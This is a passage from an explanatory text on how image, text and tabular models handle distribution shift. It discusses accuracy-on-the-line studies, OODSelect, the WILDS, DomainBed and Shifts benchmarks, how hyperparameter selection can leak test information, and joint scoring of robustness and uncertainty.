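| Y | 97% | 1.88 | 1.43 | 92% | 91% | −1 point |

A developer should use Y, because it is more accurate on both kinds of data. A researcher may be more interested in X, whose training method apparently does something that ordinary training does not.

A poor model can also have high effective robustness. Suppose PyramidNet gives a random answer half the time. Its accuracy falls to about 54% on the original images and 53% on the new ones. If the line continues that far down, it predicts about 37% on the new images, so the model has an effective robustness of 16 points. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also measure *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes. For this altered PyramidNet, it is −43 points.

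Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models, including 86 that other researchers had designed to be robust. Most of the robustness techniques provided no effective robustness on natural shifts such as ImageNetV2. Robustness to artificial corruptions was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts, which is a serious limitation of the ImageNet-C results. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images with tiny changes designed to cause errors) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on similar frames from a video, but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

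The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of 1.5 points on one comparison, though another network, trained on 300 million images, had −0.2. CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, was also slightly above the line in Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

### Shifts that break the line

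Miller and colleagues found clear exceptions. In Camelyon17, models detect tumours in tissue images, and the shifted images come from a hospital absent from training. Among models with 95% matched accuracy, shifted accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The variation remained when they averaged ten training runs of each model, so it wasn't only due to the random seed.

Adding independent random noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images also weakened the pattern, to an R² of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues instead added noise with the same covariance as the images, in which neighbouring pixels tend to vary together, R² rose to 0.93.

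Their theory helps explain this. They consider two classes of data points, each forming a round cloud in d dimensions with spread σ, and classifiers that separate them with a flat boundary. The shift scales the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves the clouds by a distance β in a random direction. With probability 1 − δ, a classifier's shifted accuracy on the probit scale differs from α/γ times its matched accuracy by at most

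(β / γσ) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

With β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and 95% confidence, this is about 0.004 for 100,000 dimensions and 0.14 for 100. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly unrelated to the features any particular classifier uses, so the shift affects all the classifiers in much the same way. The proof fails if somebody chooses the direction after seeing the classifiers. It also gives no guarantee when the shift happens to change a feature that some of the models rely on, as with the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

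Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that higher matched accuracy went with *lower* shifted accuracy on several real datasets. They argue that other researchers have missed this by selecting which models to study by matched accuracy. If the models that do best on shifted data give up some matched accuracy, those researchers discard them before seeing their shifted scores. On Waterbirds with early stopping, for example, a researcher who chose by average accuracy would have discarded group DRO.

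This criticism applies mainly to studies that compare a few tuned models. Miller and colleagues deliberately included poor and partly trained models, but even a large collection may lack the kind of model that would depart from the linear trend between matched and shifted accuracy. Their finding covers mostly ordinary training, so we can't infer from it how models with a different approach would have done.

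*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with *nuisance features*, which have nothing to do with the answer, can also be enough to make the correlation between matched and shifted accuracy negative. Intuitively, a model has to use these features to fit the wrong labels in its training data. This may do little harm on matched data, but it makes the model sensitive to any shift in the features.

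### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks for robustness to spurious correlations don't include shifts that would make those correlations harmful. They call these benchmarks *misspecified*, meaning that the benchmarks don't test what their designers intended. They therefore reject accuracy on the line as evidence that spurious correlations rarely matter in practice.

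An earlier paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives the condition in words. The link between the non-causal feature and the answer must, under the shift, either reverse or have a sufficiently lower signal-to-noise ratio. If the condition holds, matched and shifted accuracy should not be strongly positively correlated.

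A shift must weaken the spurious correlation sufficiently to change which classifier scores higher. Suppose that the background is typical in 90% of training pictures and that a classifier can identify an animal by its shape only 80% of the time. On matched data, a classifier that uses the background beats one that uses the shape by 90% to 80%. If the background is typical in 85% of the shifted pictures, the spurious correlation has weakened, but the background classifier still wins by 85% to 80%. A benchmark with this shift would lead researchers to prefer the background classifier. The order reverses only if the background is typical in fewer than 80% of the shifted pictures.

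Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still had "accuracy on the line", meaning that models with higher matched accuracy also tended to have higher shifted accuracy. For future benchmarks, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation in the world.

Their argument would explain a puzzling result from DomainBed, a collection of image benchmarks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well on it as specialised methods. If the benchmarks contain no harmful shift in spurious correlations, methods that remove those correlations have no advantage. The result could also mean that the methods don't work. Group DRO's success on Waterbirds is some evidence against this, although many of the other methods don't get the background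 labels it used.

The argument has two limits. A missing line does not prove that a benchmark contains a harmful spurious correlation, since random noise on CIFAR-10 also weakened the line. A benchmark can also be a poor test of spurious correlations and still be a fair sample of the shifts that developers face. If new cameras and new hospitals usually leave the harmful correlations intact, developers would be right to rely on matched accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues show that the line is weak evidence that spurious correlations are harmless, but they do not show that harmful shifts are common.

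### Searching for subsets with OODSelect

A dataset can also contain harmful shifts that disappear in the average. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find them. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the matched training data.
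2. Record which shifted examples each model gets right.
3. Search for a subset of S shifted examples on which models with *higher* matched accuracy have *lower* accuracy.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. The researchers therefore give each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1, start from some set of weights, and adjust them step by step to reduce

r(matched accuracy, accuracy on the weighted subset) + λ(S − Σ s_j)².

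Here r is the correlation across models, computed with accuracies on the probit scale. The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size. The table gives the largest subsets for which the researchers report a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Task | Shifted data | Shifted examples | Subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | different demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
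| Camelyon17 | hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs) | another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17 | hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | another camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation between matched and shifted accuracy was 0.85 across all the shifted chest X-rays, but −0.98 in the subset of 5,000 that the method selected. It was 0.86 in a random subset of the same size and −0.40 in the 5,000 most misclassified X-rays, so the method does not simply select hard images.

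Searching for a negative correlation could produce one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets using 60% of the models, tuned the search on another 20% and calculated the final correlations on the remaining 20%. When they used different network designs for the search and the final test, the correlations changed in strength but the conclusions held. This is good evidence that better models do worse on some of these examples. The finding conflicts with the simple difficulty model of Recht and colleagues, in which a more skilled model is more likely to classify any given image correctly.

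The sizes of the subsets are much easier to misread. Suppose two models classify 100 shifted images. Both are right on 60 and wrong on 15. Only the better model is right on another 15, and only the weaker model is right on the last 10. The better model wins by 75 to 70. Now remove six of the images that only the better model gets right. On the remaining 94, the weaker model wins by 70 to 69. The ranking therefore reverses on 94% of the data, although the weaker model has an advantage on only 10 images. Correlations across thousands of models are more complicated, but the search can enlarge a subset in the same way. The figure of 77% for chest X-rays therefore doesn't mean that better models do worse for 77% of patients.

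Testing on held-out models also doesn't show that the subset would extend to new examples. Extending it requires a way to recognise new members. Salaudeen and colleagues found that models with better overall performance did worse on X-rays of patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, including the heart). This is a useful lead for a hospital, but one category of pleural findings made up 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set, too small a difference to identify the subset. The researchers tried to describe the photographs using vision and language models, but the results were inconsistent.

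It is also uncertain whether spurious correlations are the cause. The hospital systems in the X-ray data used different annotation guidelines. A model that has learned the training hospitals' guidelines well will disagree more often with labels that follow other guidelines, so its apparent failures may come from a conditional shift in the labels.

ImageNet-A is a simpler example of how selecting examples by model errors can distort a comparison. It contains only pictures that one ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet scored near chance on ImageNet-A, while scores rose steeply among more accurate models. The slope changes at that point because ResNet-50 was used as the filter. OODSelect selects examples with many models and tests on others, so it depends less on any one model, but its subsets are still specific to a kind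 of model and training data. Among vision-language models not trained for these tasks, matched and shifted accuracy had strongly positive correlations on the same subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00.

In the preprint's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues call the positive correlation "often an artifact" of combining different examples. In the published abstract, they write that it "can be" one, and this weaker claim fits the evidence better.

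### Predicting the rank and the level

Even if matched and shifted accuracy follow a perfect line, a developer with only matched data can predict only how the models will rank. Predicting how accurate a model will be on shifted data also requires the line's slope and position, which normally requires labelled shifted data. For example, model accuracies followed a straight line on each of the three versions of the new ImageNet set, but the average score differed by 14 points across the versions. Before collecting the new images, nobody could have used the matched scores to tell whether accuracy would fall by 12 points or rise by 2.

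A high R² is also less reassuring for choosing between similar models. The ImageNet models ranged in original accuracy from 21% to 83%, and almost any test would rank AlexNet below PNASNet. A developer is more likely to be choosing between PNASNet at 82.9% and NASNet at 82.5%. On ImageNetV2, NASNet came first and PNASNet third. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts like this one, ordinary models stay within one point of the line. Two such models could still swap places if their predicted shifted accuracies were less than two points apart.

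Other methods try to predict the level from *unlabelled* shifted data. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as an estimate of its accuracy. This works if the model stays calibrated, but not for a model like classifier B, whose confidence stayed the same when its accuracy fell.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten such prediction methods on 29 shifted datasets and provides 1,444 trained models so that everyone can test on the same ones. According to *ODP-Bench*, earlier comparisons rarely covered datasets with new domains or changes in the proportions of subgroups. The methods worked on some kinds of shift, such as artificial corruptions, but not on all of the complex real ones. A developer could use them as a warning signal, but would still need labelled examples to measure the model's accuracy at a new hospital.

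### Calibration and shift detection

Recht, Taori, Miller and their colleagues compared models' accuracy on matched and shifted test sets. A linear relationship between those accuracies doesn't imply one between calibration errors. Temperature scaling, for example, changes a model's calibration but not its accuracy, so models with the same accuracy on both test sets can have very different calibration errors.

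A line for calibration could still exist for some other reason, but the experiments so far give little support for one that holds generally. The experiments of Ovadia, Roschewitz, Lawal and their colleagues all include cases where the method or setting that did better on matched or mildly shifted data was no longer better under a stronger shift. These studies compare methods or settings, not thousands of trained models, so they don't rule out a line for some families of models.

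The evidence on shift detection is more direct. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) finds no simple relation between matched accuracy and detection of shifted inputs, because the result depends on how the detection method and the training strategy interact. Earlier researchers had suggested that accurate models might seem better at shift detection because detectors often mistake misclassified matched inputs for shifted ones. The paper therefore reports detection separately for correctly and incorrectly classified matched inputs. The two scores differed by roughly 10%, and the gap was largest for methods that use the model's own confidence. A model can thus score better on shift detection by making fewer mistakes on matched data, even if it is no better at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

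## Collections of real shifted data

Several of the shifts in Miller and colleagues' comparison, including the tumour images that did not follow the linear trend, come from a benchmark called *WILDS*. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built it from ten datasets in which the training and test data come from different hospitals, cameras, countries, users or years. They worked with specialists in each field to choose splits and scores that match how people would use the models.

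### Ten datasets divided by domain

Every example in WILDS has an input, a correct answer and a *domain*, such as the hospital that supplied it. If P_d is the distribution of examples from domain d, the training and test distributions are two mixtures with different weights:

P_train = Σ a_d P_d and P_test = Σ b_d P_d.

In *domain generalisation*, the test domains are all new, so a_d is 0 wherever b_d is positive. In *subpopulation shift*, every test domain also occurs in training, but the proportions change. Models are then usually scored on the domain where they do worst, as with Waterbirds. Some datasets combine both kinds of shift.

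| Dataset | Task | Domains | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | name the animal in a photograph | 323 cameras | new domains |
| Camelyon17 | detect tumours in tissue | 5 hospitals | new domains |
| RxRx1 | tell which genetic treatment cells received | 51 laboratory batches | new domains |
| OGB-MolPCBA | predict a molecule's results in 128 laboratory tests | 120,084 molecular structures | new domains |
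| GlobalWheat | find the heads of wheat in a field | 47 photo sessions | new domains |
| CivilComments | detect toxic comments | mentions of 8 demographic identities | subpopulations |
| FMoW | classify land use from satellite images | 16 years, 5 regions | both |
| PovertyMap | estimate wealth from satellite images | 23 countries, urban and rural | both |
| Amazon | predict the star rating of a review | thousands of reviewers | both |
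| Py150 | complete a line of code | 8,421 code repositories | both |

Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if ordinary models did much worse after the shift, so WILDS can't be used to estimate how often real shifts do harm. They rejected a large set of driving scenes because a model that listed the objects in each picture lost little accuracy in new weather, at new times or in new places. They also rejected many shifts in the date or product category of online reviews, which caused only modest drops.

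In records of police stops in New York, model accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between locations. Training a model specifically on the groups or locations with the lowest accuracy didn't help, so the differences did not come from a distribution shift. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records for those groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

### A fair measure of the gap

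Koh and colleagues point out that the easiest measure of a shift's effect, the difference between a model's score on held-out data from the training domains and its score on the test domains, mixes two causes. A wheat detector trained in Europe might do worse in North America because the fields look unfamiliar. It might also do worse because the wheat there grows more densely, which would lower the score of a detector trained in North America too.

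Separating the causes requires keeping the test data fixed and changing the training data. Ideally the second model would train on an equally large set from the test domains, but no WILDS dataset has enough data for this. Where possible, the researchers use a *mixed-to-test* comparison instead. They move part of the test domains' data into the training set, usually in place of other examples, and test on the rest.

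The simple comparison can understate or overstate the effect of a shift. On RxRx1 it shows a 6-point drop, from 35.9% on the training batches to 29.9% on new ones. The mixed model gets 39.8% on the new batches, so the shift lowers accuracy by about 10 points. The simple comparison shows a smaller drop because the matched test set happened to contain more of a cell type that is hard to classify. On the satellite images, accuracy in the worst region falls by about 25 points, from 57.4% to 32.3%. But the mixed model gets only 48.6% on the later images, so up to nine of the 25 points may come from harder images.

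The table gives the results for ordinary training (ERM). All scores are percentages except the one for PovertyMap, which is a correlation.

| Dataset | Score | Matched comparison | Matched | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | macro F1 | training domains | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | accuracy | training domains | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | accuracy | mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | average precision | random split | 34.4 | 27.2 |
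| GlobalWheat | accuracy per session | mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | worst-group accuracy | average of all comments | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | worst-region accuracy | mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | lower of urban and rural correlation | mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | 10th percentile of reviewers | average of all reviews | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | accuracy on class and method names | training domains | 75.4 | 67.9 |

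The gaps in the last two columns are not all comparable. On Amazon, the matched figure is the average accuracy, while the shifted figure is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. If the model were equally accurate for every reviewer and each had written, say, 75 reviews, chance alone would put the 10th percentile near 65%, which would explain about 7 of the 18 points.

The size of the gap also depends on the metric. On iWildCam, accuracy drops only from 75.7% to 71.6%, but *macro F1* drops by 16 points. Macro F1 is the average of per-species scores based on missed animals and false alarms, so a species that appears in very few pictures counts as much as a common one. Ecologists have good reason to care about rare species, but someone who only wants to discard the empty pictures, about a third of the total, may hardly notice the shift.

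### Camelyon17 from split to score

The Camelyon17 slides show lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients in the Netherlands. They were first used in a competition in which the training and test slides came from the same five hospitals, so the same material has been used with both a matched split and a shifted one. Koh and colleagues took the 50 slides on which pathologists had outlined the tumours, ten from each hospital.

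A program cut each slide into overlapping squares of 96 by 96 pixels. A square counted as tumour if its central 32 by 32 pixels contained at least one tumour pixel. The researchers then discarded enough normal squares to make the two classes equally common, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Part | Hospitals | Slides | Squares | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | first three | 30 | 302,436 | – | – |
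| Matched validation | first three | the same 30 | 33,560 | 93.2 | 5.2 |
| Shifted validation | fourth | 10 | 34,904 | 84.9 | 3.1 |
| Shifted test | fifth | 10 | 85,054 | 70.3 | 6.4 |

The accuracies are averages over ten networks that differ only in their random seed. For each network, the researchers kept the version that did best at the fourth hospital.

The average of 70.3% over ten runs has a standard error of about 2 points, so the fall from 93.2% is far too large to be seed noise. It is less clear how much of the fall the new hospital causes, because the matched validation squares come from the same slides as the training squares, and neighbouring squares share pixels. As with the brain-wave recordings from 30 people, the matched score therefore doesn't estimate accuracy on new patients, even at the first three hospitals. Accuracy on new slides from those hospitals might well be lower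 than 93.2%.

In a mixed-to-test comparison, Koh and colleagues added one slide from the fifth hospital to the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so unfamiliarity with the hospital probably lowers accuracy by at least 12 points, give or take a few for the variation between runs. The result also suggests that labelling even one local slide can help a lot when a hospital wants to adopt such a model.

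Camelyon17 also shows the risk of relying on matched data alone. When the researchers used matched validation accuracy to tune the network and decide when to stop training, that accuracy rose to 98.7%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across ten seeds. Accuracy at the fifth hospital was 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The ten networks were nearly indistinguishable on matched data but differed widely at the new hospital, as D'Amour and colleagues would have predicted.

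Koh and colleagues write that shifted scores in WILDS generally didn't vary much more between seeds than matched scores, and suggest that the many training domains and shifted validation set may explain this. For Camelyon17, at least, the spreads in the table are similar partly because of the stopping rule. Stopping training at the best score on the fourth hospital increased the spread in matched accuracy from 0.1 to 5.2 points but did not reduce the spread in test accuracy.

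The researchers chose the fifth hospital because its slides looked the most different, mainly in their staining. Its slides are therefore a hard test of robustness to stain, but the 70.3% accuracy on them is a poor estimate of accuracy at the next hospital to buy the software. Earlier work had closed the gap on a similar dataset by randomly varying the stain colours during training, which requires knowing in advance that colour is the problem.

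### Specialised training methods

WILDS includes many training domains so that methods can learn what stays the same across them. Koh and colleagues tried three such methods. Group DRO, the method from the Waterbirds experiment, concentrates on the domain with the largest error. CORAL penalises a network if the averages and covariances of its internal features differ between domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain.

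Only CivilComments showed a clear gain. Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%, and the other two methods reached about 66%, mostly because the implementation also gave extra weight to small groups. All the groups in CivilComments occur in training, so giving the rare ones more weight can help. Camelyon17 tests on slides from a hospital that is absent from training, and reweighting the three training hospitals cannot supply those slides. All three methods had lower average scores there than ordinary training. On iWildCam, CORAL gained 1.8 points, but the scores of the same ordinarily trained models differed by 6.4 points between two random sets of new cameras.

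The comparison slightly favours ordinary training (ERM), because Koh and colleagues generally tuned the settings for ERM and reused them for the other methods, adjusting only the strength of the penalty in CORAL and IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had avoided this problem in DomainBed by giving every method the same number of tuning attempts. They compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets: Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST, PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. They held out one domain of each dataset at a time for testing. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks.

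Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no algorithm beat the average of ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) by more than one point, whichever rule they used to choose the settings. ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where they compared them, for example scoring 85.7% on PACS against 84.5%. They credit a larger network, random changes to the training images and careful tuning, and add that some rival methods might overtake ERM with the same help. Much of the earlier progress may therefore have come from comparing new methods with weak versions of ordinary training, although another explanation is that these benchmarks lack the harmful spurious correlations that such methods remove.

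DomainBed is also less realistic than WILDS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who created DomainBed, ask why a network trained on photographs should recognise cartoons, when anyone who needed a cartoon classifier could label a few cartoons.

### How choosing a model can leak the answer

Training methods have settings, and somebody has to choose them. DomainBed compares three ways of doing so:

- **Training-domain validation:** choose the settings that do best on held-out images from the training domains.
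- **Leave-one-domain-out:** hold out each training domain in turn, choose the settings with the best average on the held-out domains, and retrain on all of them.
- **Test-domain validation:** choose the settings that do best on some images from the test domain.

| Choice of settings | ERM, average of seven datasets | Best other method | ERM on Colored MNIST | IRM on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
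| Training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) | 58.5 | 70.2 |

(MMD is a relative of CORAL that matches feature distributions in another way.)

Colored MNIST shows why test-domain validation is a form of cheating. Each of its three domains serves in turn as the test domain, and colour usually matches the label in the first two but not in the third. If the test domain is one of the first two, colour is nearly useless in the combined training data, so a network should learn shape and get about 75% accuracy. If the test domain is the third, the network learns colour and gets about 10%. The average over the three is about 53%, close to ERM's 52.0%, whereas a classifier that always used shape would average 75%.

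When the third domain is held out for testing, a model that relies on colour scores 85% in validation on the training domains, while one that relies on shape scores 75%. Validation on the test domain reverses this ranking because colour stops working there, and IRM's score rises by 18 points. Luck with particular images can't explain the rise, since the researchers chose the settings on 20% of the test domain's images and measured accuracy on the other 80%. Validation on the test domain leaks the direction of the shift, which developers wouldn't know before deployment.

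Comparisons are most misleading when two methods are tuned under different rules. Researchers who tuned IRM on the test domain and ERM on the training domains would report an 18-point advantage for IRM, but when both are tuned on the training domains, IRM is 0.2 points behind. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that many papers did not say how they had chosen their settings. They argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that researchers should label any results that used the test domain for tuning and limit how often they consult it.

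Leave-one-domain-out did worst, even though it seems like the right rule for new domains. Most of the loss comes from Colored MNIST, where holding out a second domain leaves only one to learn from. On the other six datasets, ERM's average falls only from 69.5 to 68.7.

Koh and colleagues use a separate shifted validation set instead of a matched one, such as the fourth hospital in Camelyon17. This measures how well a model performs on a new hospital without using data from the fifth, which is reserved for testing. Compared with matched validation, it raised the test score by 4.5 points on Camelyon17, 1.2 on iWildCam, and less than one point on the other four datasets they checked. The argument for shifted validation is stronger than this evidence, since even the gain on Camelyon17 is less than two standard errors.

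### Larger pretrained models

The main WILDS leaderboard is for methods that use the supplied data and the default networks, and a separate one allows larger networks and extra training data. A second version of the benchmark, described on the WILDS website, added unlabelled data to eight datasets and left the labelled data and scores unchanged. Many methods that used the unlabelled data did no better than ordinary training. The only clear successes were on Camelyon17 and FMoW, with methods that rely heavily on altering the training images.

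On iWildCam, larger pretrained networks have raised scores more than specialised methods have. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a page that collects published scores, lists a macro F1 of 41.4 for ordinary training of a large vision transformer. That is 10 points more than Koh and colleagues got with a much smaller network. The highest score, 46, came from a different way of fine-tuning a large transformer, from December 2022. Variants of CORAL score about 34. In one set of runs, two methods that use unlabelled images scored 35.2 and 36.1, compared with 33.3 for ordinary training.

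Different groups obtained these scores under different conditions. The entries date from 2022 and 2023, so newer models may score well above 46. The gap may remain even though the best score almost equals the smaller network's matched score of 47.0, because a larger network presumably does better on familiar cameras too. The larger network's pretraining data may also have included similar pictures.

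### Tables and changes over time

Most of these datasets contain images or text. TableShift (2023) contains tabular data, such as survey answers and health records, and Dimitriadis and colleagues describe it as 15 tasks with two possible answers each. Its main result is that accuracy on shifted data again rose roughly in line with matched accuracy. Robustness methods could narrow the gap between the two, but they lowered matched accuracy. The gap also tended to be larger when the frequency of the two answers had changed more, which suggests that label shift is an important part of the problem.

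Wild-Time (2022) covers shifts over time, rather than the shifts between places and people that make up most of WILDS. It trains models on earlier years of five datasets, including news headlines and hospital records, and tests them on later years. Performance dropped by 20% on average, and existing methods did little to prevent the drop.

Time does not always matter this much; the drops on online reviews are modest. But testing on later data can also expose a weakness that a matched test would miss. In FMoW, Koh and colleagues found differences in accuracy between world regions only when they tested on later years. Checking each region separately on images from the training years would not have revealed them.

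### Domain labels and uncertainty

Malinin and colleagues make two criticisms of WILDS. One is that it assumes models can see each example's domain label, both in training and in testing, although many real applications have no such labels. This is right about training, where every WILDS example comes with its domain. Whether that is unrealistic depends on the application. A developer will normally know which hospital supplied a slide but may not know every user's demographic group. Ordinary training ignores the labels, except when researchers use them to build the validation set or calculate the validation score.

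WILDS allows a model to receive the domain label at test time in some applications but doesn't generally require it, so the criticism is mostly wrong about testing. For CivilComments, Koh and colleagues want high accuracy in every group without telling the model which group a comment mentions. Only the evaluator needs the group labels, to calculate the worst-group score. On Camelyon17, a label identifying the fifth hospital would be of little use by itself to a model that has never seen a slide from there.

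The other criticism is that the WILDS benchmark scores only predictions, although researchers could use its datasets to assess uncertainty. Koh and colleagues discuss letting a model abstain, so that a pathologist checks the doubtful tissue or a wildlife expert checks the doubtful photograph. They also warn that it is hard to keep the abstention rate at the intended level after a shift. But they don't measure any of this, which matters most where accuracy is poor. Two models that each classify 70% of the squares from the fifth hospital correctly get the same WILDS score, even if one is unsure about most of its mistakes and the other is confident about all of them.

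## Scoring robustness and uncertainty together

If two models are equally accurate at the fifth hospital, the one that is unsure about its mistakes is more useful. *Shifts* proposed a test in 2021 that takes this into account. Until then, most researchers had measured robustness by how far accuracy falls on shifted data, and had often measured uncertainty by how well it separates shifted inputs from matched ones. *Shifts* calls robustness and uncertainty "two halves of a common whole" and scores them jointly on a mixture of matched and shifted data. It uses the information about which inputs have shifted only to analyse the results.

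### The five Shifts datasets

The technology company Yandex supplied most of the data for the first three datasets. In 2022, Malinin and colleagues added brain scans and measurements from a cargo ship.

| Task | Training and matched test data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the temperature, or one of nine classes of cloud and precipitation | September to early April, in tropical, dry and mild climates | mid-May to early July, in snowy and polar climates |
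| Translate English into Russian | mostly news and parliamentary text | Reddit posts with slang, typing errors and emojis |
| Predict where nearby vehicles will go | Moscow in dry weather | Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, including rain and snow |
| Mark multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans | Rennes, Bordeaux, Lyon and Best | Lausanne |
| Estimate a ship's engine power | a range of wind speeds and dates | other wind speeds and dates |

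Each dataset also has matched and shifted development data for tuning. The shifted development data differ from the shifted test data, so they don't fully reveal what the final test contains. For weather, the shifted development data come from snowy climates in July and August and include no polar records.

The table gives some of the original baseline results. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation. The lesion score is a Dice score adjusted so that patients with more lesions don't automatically get higher scores.

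| Score | Model | Matched | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather class, accuracy (%) | single | 66.7 | 44.5 |
| Temperature, typical error (°C) | single | 1.60 | 2.60 |
| Translation, BLEU | ensemble | 30.1 | 21.5 |
| Vehicle paths, average error | ensemble | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| Lesions, adjusted Dice (%) | ensemble | 71.4 | 59.5 |
| Ship power, typical error (kW) | ensemble | 1,243 | 1,895 |

These models date from 2021 and 2022, and newer ones may do better. The drops don't measure the effect of unfamiliarity alone. A program that always gives the most common weather class is right 37.9% of the time on the matched data but 30.0% on the shifted data, so the shifted data are probably harder for any model. The hospitals in the lesion data also follow different guidelines for marking lesions, which could lower a model's score even if it found the same lesions as before.

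Ships rarely sail fast in severe weather, so a model trained on the ship data can learn a spurious link between speed and weather that tests on real voyages won't reveal. Malinin and colleagues therefore used a physics model to simulate all combinations of conditions, including rare ones. An ensemble of symbolic models, which have a more rigid form than neural networks, had a typical error of 1,204 kW on this simulation, compared with 1,427 to 1,498 kW for the three neural ensembles. On the real shifted data, the symbolic ensemble had the largest error of the four, 2,341 kW. Even a test on real shifted data can therefore rank models higher when they do worse on rare combinations, although the simulation simplifies reality.

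### Retention curves

The joint score is the area under a *retention curve*, and lower is better. The curve shows how much error remains as a person takes over the most uncertain cases. Evaluators build it by replacing the most uncertain prediction with the true answer, recalculating the mean error over all cases, and repeating until no predictions are left.

Suppose a model makes five predictions with errors of 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6, for a mean error of 2. If its uncertainty estimates rank the errors perfectly, the first replacement removes the error of 6 and lowers the mean over all five cases to 0.8. With a random ranking, each replacement removes a fifth of the original error on average. The last column shows a more accurate model, whose errors are 30% as large but whose uncertainty estimates are useless.

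| Predictions kept | Perfect ranking | Random ranking | More accurate model, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Area** | **0.40** | **1.00** | **0.30** |

The more accurate model wins, 0.30 to 0.40, even though its uncertainty is unrelated to where it makes errors. Readers can't tell this from the two areas alone.

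The random ranking's area is always half the mean error, so it can be used to check published scores. In the translation task, the average quality score is 26.8 for a single model and 27.2 for the ensemble. If the error is 100 minus this score, random rankings would give areas of 36.6 and 36.4. The reported areas are 34.8 and 34.6, so the uncertainty estimates reduce the area by only about 5%. The ensemble's area is 0.2 lower than the single model's, but its better translations would give it almost exactly the same advantage with a random ranking, so this is weak evidence that ensembles have better uncertainty estimates for translation.

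*Shifts* acknowledges that the area can depend more on the predictions than on the uncertainty, especially when most errors are about the same size. It therefore adds a second curve, which requires a threshold for an acceptable error, such as one degree for temperature. The curve treats the most certain predictions as acceptable and compares them with those that really are. At each retention level, its F1 score is

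F1 = 2 × (acceptable predictions kept) / (predictions kept + all acceptable predictions).

With a threshold of 1 in the example, the perfectly ranked model has three acceptable predictions and the more accurate model has four. Averaged over the five levels from 20% to 100%, F1 is 0.78 for perfect ranking and 0.65 for the more accurate model, where higher is better. The F1 curve reverses the order of the two models, but it still doesn't isolate uncertainty, because a model with more acceptable predictions has a higher F1 when it keeps every prediction.

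### The case for a joint score

A hospital may not care whether a low error comes from good predictions or from good referrals. If a doctor can correct one scan in five, the more accurate model in the example is the better choice, even though its referrals are random. It leaves a mean error of 0.48, compared with 0.8 for the perfectly ranked model. If the doctor can correct two in five, the perfectly ranked model is better, with a mean error of 0.2 compared with 0.36.

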